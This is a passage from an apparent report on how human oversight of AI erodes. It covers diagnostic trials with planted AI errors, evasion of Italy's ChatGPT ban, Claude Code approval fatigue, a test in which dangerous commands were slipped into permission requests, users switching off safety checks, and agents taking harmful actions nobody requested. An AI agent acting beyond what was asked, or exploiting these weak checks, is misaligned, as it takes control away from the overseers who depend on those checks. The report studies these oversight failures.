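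Most of the recent trials with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 85%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

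The Pakistani trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, since all the physicians had it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

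In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

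That is a good result for AI as an assistant. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how well the physicians served as a check on the AI.

| AI's answer | Physician's first answer | Number of decisions | Right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them. That is a catch rate of 34%, about the level at which the refund company stops paying for review. In 17 cases a physician gave up a right answer and got the question wrong. In the other 44, the physician had been wrong from the start, and nobody then found the right answer. So most of the errors that got through had little to do with deference. The physicians didn't know the answer either, and telling them to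 be more sceptical wouldn't have supplied it. (Seeing the AI's answer may have discouraged some of them from thinking again, though.)

Sources seem to make wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, the sources may have made checking worse, though developers often add them to make it easier.

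Programmers miss errors too, even though they can run code to test it, which nobody can do with a diagnosis. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues, which found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The study used an early model. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

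### When the reviewer makes the result worse

As with the recruiters, the physicians in the dermatology study were less accurate using the AI than the AI would have been alone: it would have got 87.5% of cases right, about five percentage points more than they did. The physicians caught 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where it was right.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a wider gap. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians, even though it did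 well alone, so over-reliance can't have been the main problem.

Later trials show larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians working with the AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

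If human reviewers cost money and lower the average score, a firm can use these results to argue that the AI has earned permission to work without them. For the task in the trial, that argument has some merit. But in written cases the AI receives all the relevant facts, already organized, whereas a physician in a clinic has to find them and may notice that the patient doesn't match the notes. A good average also doesn't rule out rare, severe failures.

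*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for over-reliance and found none. The researchers tested whether a computer could tell from physicians' notes which consultations had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians mostly agreed, and the test doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught. The trial does suggest that results from experiments with planted errors don't transfer directly to a clinic.

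### Remedies

Warnings about specific cases can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

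Testing this remedy with planted errors probably makes it look more effective than it is. If a researcher changes one model's correct answer to a wrong one, other models are not especially likely to make the same mistake, so their ratings will expose it. Natural mistakes are harder to expose because the other models may share them. If they do, the traffic light would be green, and the physician might check less carefully than without it.

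Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. This reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still changed to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. The method is also expensive because the reviewer has to do the whole task. At the refund desk, having a clerk decide before seeing the agent's decision costs about $20 per case, compared with $6 for a review, which cancels the agent's savings.

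Explanations have a poor record as a substitute for restrictions. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Explanations therefore help most with tasks that people could check anyway, since someone who can't judge a diagnosis probably can't judge the argument for it.

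### What makes people delegate more

A run of correct answers might make people less careful. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

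Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still got more than half of their answers wrong after a wrong suggestion. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error-free start, because every radiologist had one. That would have required a second group that saw some errors early on.

People may also find it hard to learn from experience when to stop trusting an AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who diagnosed cases before and after consulting AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Without feedback, reviewers may not notice that they defer too much.

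The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Some experiments find that people rely on automation more when they are hurried, perhaps because they have less attention to spare. Others find that they rely on it less, according to the review of earlier work in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology. A firm that doubles a reviewer's caseload therefore can't assume that the reviewer will catch the same share of the AI's errors, or that the share will fall by any particular amount.

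Money and competition are central to the economic argument, but these experiments barely examine them. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people alert, but he offered every group the same bonus, so his experiment can't test this. None of the experiments described here tests competition directly. Recruiters didn't lose clients to faster colleagues who accepted the AI's advice unread, and physicians didn't have to keep up with a rival clinic that saw more patients because it had stopped checking. A direct test could pay reviewers according to how they rank against each other and tell some of them that the others were approving the AI's work without reading it.

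The participants also had little to lose. A recruiter who made poor decisions lost part of a $20 bonus, and a physician who missed a planted error put no real patient at risk. People may check more carefully when they are treating real patients and could be sued. But the sessions were short, often about an hour, so they can't capture the boredom of reviewing for months, which may make people check less carefully.

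Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most real work, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Researchers have little choice about this, because measuring a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 errors. If an agent gets 1.2% of cases wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 cases to see 60 errors, and the 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed 264 cases between them. A firm has enough cases, but it would have to plant errors in them to measure a comparable catch rate.

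### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A complete ban avoids the problem of inattentive reviewers if people obey it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Those concerns were about privacy rather than errors, and the block covered trivial uses as well as consequential ones. But because it began suddenly and applied only in Italy, economists could compare Italian software developers with those in neighbouring countries, using public records of their work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

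The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The figure covers only software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a given day, such a developer had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't measurably fall, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

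The economists' 2024 paper replaced that one and reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days on each side of the ban, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two business days after the ban. ChatGPT may have been wasting their time with faulty answers or distracting them.

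In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) think four days is too short to judge the ban's effect. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners lost the most. The two findings about beginners could both be true, since the early boost was already shrinking within days and may have turned into a loss later. The longer period also has a weakness, because only Italy had the ban and anything else that affected Italian developers that month would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT.

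A loss of 6.4% is far smaller than a loss of half their output, but it still gives people some reason to resist a restriction. Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the ban's first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. One kind of connection to Tor, a network that conceals who is visiting a site, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

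These are national figures, so they don't show how many people reached ChatGPT or whether developers were among them. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell because developers spent time getting around the ban. The later paper found no overall fall in output, so there is little need for that explanation. Both papers found an immediate increase in circumvention, so evasion can begin to weaken a ban on its first day, long before anyone proposes to repeal it.

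Companies have more control than a national regulator over the devices people use for work. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies prohibit circumvention tools on their machines and networks, so evasion may have happened mostly on private ones. These rules protect the company's systems, but they can also move AI use to places where the company can't log it or check the results.

Italian developers could also still legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, because the ban covered one product rather than all use of AI for coding.

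## Usage records and surveys of deployed AI

An experiment can show that people approve an AI system's mistakes, but not how many organisations have stopped checking for them. That evidence has to come from ordinary use: download counts, AI companies' logs, surveys of people who build agents, and the lists of AI systems that US government agencies must publish. These sources show agents gaining authority quickly in software development and more slowly elsewhere. They show much less about whether anyone had evidence that the agents were reliable before granting that authority.

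### Tools that let agents act

An agent can only do what its tools allow. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server is a program that provides one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar and one that adds meetings to it.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024, when the standard came out, and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the tools into three classes. Perception tools, such as web search, read data. Reasoning tools analyse or plan without changing anything outside the agent. Action tools make outside changes, such as editing a file, sending an email, moving cryptocurrency or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced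 degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. Perception tools are still the largest class by number published, at 51% of all tools compared with 36% for action tools.

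Tools for particular programs, such as calendars, drove the rise at first, but later most of it came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads included some ability to act. This shift makes restrictions harder to write. A firm can block a tool that sends refunds, but it has to judge each use of a browser tool in context, because the same tool can open the returns policy or log in to the bank.

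Outside developers can also give an agent access to new tools before the AI company does. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots. When a company releases a feature slowly, it restricts only its own product.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in the O*NET job database and then to an occupation. O*NET surveys workers on how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and scores the answers from 0 to 100. Stein counts scores from 50 to 75 as medium stakes and anything above 75 as high. Most action tools fall in the medium range, alongside jobs such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with far more action tools than one would expect given its high stakes.

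The score applies to a whole job, so it can overstate or understate the stakes of a single tool. Stein found that tools in high-stakes jobs usually handle the safer parts, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Systems administration gets a medium score, yet an agent with a systems administrator's tools can delete a company's live database. The scale fits general-purpose tools worst, because the stakes of operating a browser, for example, depend on which page is open.

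Servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein sees a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse. That is a 34-fold rise. But the total number of tools grew about 36-fold in the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown along with everything else. (The comparison is rough, since one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.)

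### What a download measures

Stein warns against treating a download as an action, because it records only an installation. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and those records cover only two software registries. They miss tools that run on a remote server or that a chatbot company has already built in. They also count repeat installations, so a team that sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download each day without using the tool more.

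The share of action tools also depends on the assumption that each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a browser server only to read web pages, the server's tools for clicking and typing still add to the action total. Some of the rise to 65% could therefore reflect how publishers bundle their tools.

Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and other IT tools account for 90% of server downloads but only 80% of uses on Smithery, a registry that records some actual use, so the sample leans towards programmers. Still, the growth in action tools is too large to dismiss, and it shows that developers are giving agents the means to act. Other records are needed to show how often the agents act and whether a person approves each step first.

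### How much freedom programmers give an agent

AI companies' logs contain some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on about a million actions by agents that other firms built with its models. A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed over several months. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

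Users also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. At the time of the study, Claude Code required permission for each action by default, but users could turn this requirement off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic attributes the change largely to growing trust. The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were changing their habits as well as getting better software. Data from the company's own staff provide some evidence that the trust was justified. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the closest example in these logs of an AI earning more autonomy through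 better performance, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The same curve could appear even if users' trust in the agent never changed. Some new users may dislike the permission questions from the start and take a few weeks to find the setting that turns them off.

The mix of users matters too. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anybody who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differed from casual ones from the start, and the published curve doesn't separate people who loosened their settings from people who never wanted approvals and used the product more. The mix of users may also have affected turn lengths, since the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests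 that the newcomers, and people returning from holiday hobby projects to ordinary work, may explain the fall.

Trust probably explains part of the rise in auto-approval, but these data can't show how much. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows how far the mix of users and tasks can distort a comparison. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and five per instruction from a novice. But when Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% to the number of actions, or about 40% in all. Most of the raw gap seems to come from differences in the work and in people's occupations.

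The follow-up doesn't update the figures on turn length or auto-approval, but it shows that the work changed. Repairing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, including deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software can reach customers at once, whereas a faulty repair may still have to pass a test. People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

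### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be a clerk who stops approving each refund and instead monitors them on screen.

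Many programmers may well do that, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful supervision. People who approve each step have little need to interrupt, so the change of settings would by itself cause some increase. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs don't record how many mistakes users missed, or whether they were watching at the time.

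Watching the AI work also suits software development better than most other jobs. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo a change, but a clerk who notices a wrong payment may be too late to stop it.

Anthropic's data on other firms' agents are broader but less detailed. The company had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible.

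The supervised share is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't involved. Claude may also have missed some supervision, since a customer's staff may review the work where Anthropic can't observe it. People took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could also be much higher than 0.8%, because that figure is a share of actions, and most actions are small steps such as opening a file. If an agent takes a hundred steps to answer each complaint and the last is an email to the customer, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but every complaint involves an irreversible action. Even 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 actions.

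Claude also rated the risk of each kind of action from 1 to 10. It gave retrieving patient records an average of 4.4 and autonomous cryptocurrency trading only 2.2, although Stein's scale puts financial trading among the highest-stakes work. The difference may be partly because Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security tests, so the logs may overstate some dangers and understate others.

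Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things. More basically, METR's estimate is the task length at which the model fails half the time, so a user may have good reason to stop an agent well before that point.

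### Approval fatigue

Turning off approvals matters less if people weren't reading them anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

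A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they were willing to say no. But users can reject a plan because they disagree about what to build, whereas a permission request is mostly about whether a command is dangerous. Plan rejections are therefore limited evidence of how carefully users review commands.

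Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

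An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review the commands it let through would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Those testers caught a much smaller share of errors than the poor reviewer at the refund desk, who caught 30% and wasn't worth the fee. They worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers protecting their own company's systems might do better. The decline over a session is the more useful result, because most earlier experiments on over-reliance were too short to show it.

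Records from real sessions in May and June 2026 show a difference in the same direction. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one, and the flagging may have picked out different kinds of sessions in each.

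By then, many users had found ways to avoid the questions. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, often one broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that its engineers had been bypassing the checks altogether out of fatigue.

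Most of that is erosion by this report's definitions, because few people who write a broad rule in a hurry have measured how often the agent does something destructive. But approval caught so little in the test that the restriction had already lost much of its effect while the permission questions were still appearing. Removing approval may therefore have reduced safety less than the settings suggest.

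Anthropic later made the automated check the default for most individual and team users, starting on 14 August 2026. The company had tested the check first, so this change is easier to justify than the users' own shortcuts. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and says that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code submissions. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the most dangerous cases are left to human reviewers, who it had found did not pay enough attention.

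Future figures on auto-approval won't be comparable with those from early 2026. New users no longer have to approve each action manually by default, so those who never change the settings will be counted as using auto-approval whether or not they trust the AI.

### Builders who keep agents on short runs

Programmers can decide for themselves how much freedom to give a coding agent, but in other work whoever builds the agent usually decides. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses that described a system in use or in a pilot with real users.

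Of the builders who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person has to intervene, 68% said at most ven ten and 47% said fewer than five. Agents still in development ran for longer, so builders seem to have limited their autonomy before giving them to users. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps medical staff get insurance approval by checking coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. It can decide how to do each task but can't add new ones.

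Interviewed teams said they kept runs short because their problems were complex, agents didn't plan the same way each time, and long runs made users wait. The first two reasons concern reliability, which builders also named as their biggest difficulty. When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38% ranked technical performance (which includes reliability) first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. So most of these builders weren't limiting their agents mainly because regulators required it.

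Teams limited more than the number of steps. One team's agent could read live systems and write bug reports but not change anything. Other teams made agents work in a sealed test environment, where a program checked the results before they went live. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close at hand. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will take much the same gradual approach.

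This is the best evidence so far that firms restrict unreliable agents by choice. It fits the break-even calculation for the refund desk and somewhat supports Pan and colleagues' view that human involvement could remain part of agent design.

Their data don't show that the restraint will last, though. They surveyed builders once, in 2025, and much of the restraint came from a problem that builders hoped to solve. If agents become more consistent, a team that stops its agent at ten steps because of erratic planning will want to try twenty. Faster models would weaken the argument about waiting times without making agents safer.

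Whether a longer run would then be earned depends on testing, and the survey's findings on testing are less encouraging. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers. Only 39% of the surveyed builders compared their agent with people or older software doing the same work. Most relied on human judgment of the outputs, and some got feedback very late. The insurance agent's mistakes, for instance, show up only as financial losses or delays for patients. Such a team may know that users like its agent without knowing how often it fails badly.

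Two teams used a better method. An AI model scored the agent's confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the doubtful answers, and the teams also sent a random sample of the confident ones for review. The random sample lets the teams keep counting errors after most checking has stopped.

The sample has clear weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found their participants largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and companies with embarrassing systems had little reason to volunteer. Only 60 people answered the question about steps. The number of steps is also a crude measure of risk, since an agent can send a payment in one step.

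### Federal agencies and the "high-impact" label

The US government publishes the closest thing to a public record of which consequential tasks an institution gives to AI. Federal agencies must list their AI uses every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. The lists leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other secret uses. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives roughly 700 uses for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 3,611 for 2025.

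Part of the latest rise of almost 70% in disclosed US government AI use comes from changes in what agencies report. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 178 uses listed by the Energy Department in 2023 and 79 in 2024. The department then listed 340 in 2025. Its actual use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by half and then quadrupled.

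Accuracy has been a problem from the start. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 of 20 agencies. Two of the lists included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI. Most of the 2025 entries were still in preparation or being piloted, and about 9% had already been retired.

The share of consequential uses is more relevant here than the total. OMB calls a use high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, about 12% of the total, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of them were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* put the share of uses that could affect rights or safety at about 13% a year earlier, under the previous administration's slightly different definition. Agencies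 reported many more AI uses in 2025, but there is no sign that a larger share of them was consequential.

That comparison depends on agencies applying the label honestly. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts another 110 uses in a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Many of those decisions may be correct, since a system in a sensitive field can still do clerical work.

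Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to uses labeled high-impact, including testing before deployment, monitoring for harm and a way for people to appeal, or end those uses. As written, this is close to a rule that expansion must be earned. FedScoop followed up with 28 agencies and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the rule had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported safeguards for the 90 it had deployed.

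Other agencies kept using high-impact AI despite gaps in their safeguards or paperwork. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Homeland Security, with more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages, published its updated list months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Late paperwork left outsiders unable to tell whether these systems should still have been running, but it doesn't prove that safeguards were missing.

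Homeland Security's list also shows how an agency can relax a restriction without changing the rule or the system. Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category, gave no reason, and deleted the safety information it had already supplied. The department did explain a similar change for a visa database, which it described as an advanced search tool that isn't the main basis for decisions. It moved one airport screening tool in the other direction, into the high-impact category.

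Whole types of use can leave the category in the same way. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has advised that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't need the stricter safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But people often follow advice they are free to reject, as the experiments with recruiters and physicians show, so a tool meant only to support a decision may end up determining it. The agency may still be right if officials give the AI's output little weight.

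Agencies can also ask for more time or an exemption. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses under the earlier rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any waivers they grant under the current rules. An extension may be sensible if stopping a system would interrupt an important service. But even a legal extension weakens the restriction, because it lets a consequential system run before the agency has produced the required evidence.

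Human supervision of AI can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI, such as staff cuts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, attributes the view in the title to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. Losing reviewers raises the caseload of those who remain but doesn't change the annual list of AI uses.

### Use that breaks the rules

These records rarely reveal when people use AI against their employer's rules. If a clerk at the refund desk copies a case into a chatbot on a personal phone, the employer has no log of it, and in the AI company's logs it looks like any other conversation. A survey of employees could reveal such use, but only if people trusted that their answers were anonymous. The survey would also need a question about the employer's rule, because someone whose firm has no policy is using AI without permission but isn't breaking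 a rule.

Court filings are one of the few places where unchecked use of AI becomes public. Lawyers have submitted documents citing cases that an AI system invented, which anyone can discover by looking them up. These filings show that people skip verification even when it should take only a few minutes and their professional standing is at risk.

A count of such filings still doesn't give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations properly, and a real case that the AI has misdescribed is harder to spot than an invented one. The count could also rise because more lawyers are using AI, because each is checking less, or because judges and opponents have learned what to look for.

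### More use or more authority

An agent's workload and authority can grow separately, and more of either increases the expected harm from errors. Only more authority removes a limit on what the agent may do, but news reports often call both rapid adoption.

| Record | Can it show a rise in volume? | Can it show a change in tasks, authority or supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Stein's tool data | Yes, in installations | Partly, through the kinds of tools people install |
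| Anthropic's coding logs | Yes | Yes, for approval settings and types of work in one product |
| Pan and colleagues' survey | No | Only the position in 2025 |
| Federal inventories | Only in the number of systems | Partly, if agencies label uses consistently |
| Court filings with invented citations | Only for errors that somebody caught | They show missing checks but not how common these are |

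In Stein's data, server downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If action tools made up 65% of the later total, downloads of other tools also grew at least sixtyfold. The growing share of action tools is separate evidence that agents were gaining the means to change things, although new users with different needs could have caused that shift even if no existing user gave an agent more power.

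Federal lists, by contrast, name the task but not how many cases a system handles. A single entry may cover fifty cases a year or five million, so an agency could greatly expand its use of AI without adding an entry. Anyone who keeps old versions of the lists can find uses that changed category, as FedScoop did with Homeland Security's.

Anthropic's logs are the best source for separating the two, because they record approval settings, interruptions and types of work as well as the amount of use. The company could remove much of the uncertainty about its changing user base by tracking the same accounts over time and reporting how many turned off approvals, what they were working on at the time, and whether destructive errors became more common in the following weeks.

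## Case histories of restrictions set by AI developers

Usage logs can show that people loosened a limit, but they seldom show why. AI developers publish some of their reasons in usage rules, safety policies and announcements, and anyone who keeps the old versions can see what changed. Since 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have dropped several well-known restrictions and kept a few despite heavy pressure.

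AI developers set these restrictions for different reasons. A developer may fear that criminals will misuse a model even if it works perfectly, object to a use on moral grounds, or doubt that the model is reliable enough. Better reliability is a reason to lift a restriction only if the developer set it because of doubts about reliability.

### Approval for each GPT-3 product

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to outside developers in 2020. Developers had to describe any product they built with it to OpenAI and wait for approval before launching. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists detailed case-by-case requirements from March 2021. Some rules concerned misuse rather than errors. For instance, two weeks before the March requirements, OpenAI made clear that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

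On 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch their products immediately after submitting them, as long as they followed the rules. Two weeks later, and three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI also dropped the registration requirement and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

The changelog contains no evidence that the models had become reliable enough to need less review. OpenAI had at least credited progress on safety when it abolished its waiting list for new developers in November 2021. The number of applications seems a more likely reason for ending approval, because staff can read hundreds but not hundreds of thousands. Monitoring also serves a different purpose from approval, since it can catch a developer who runs a spam business but is much less likely to reveal that a permitted product gives wrong answers.

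### Medical and legal advice

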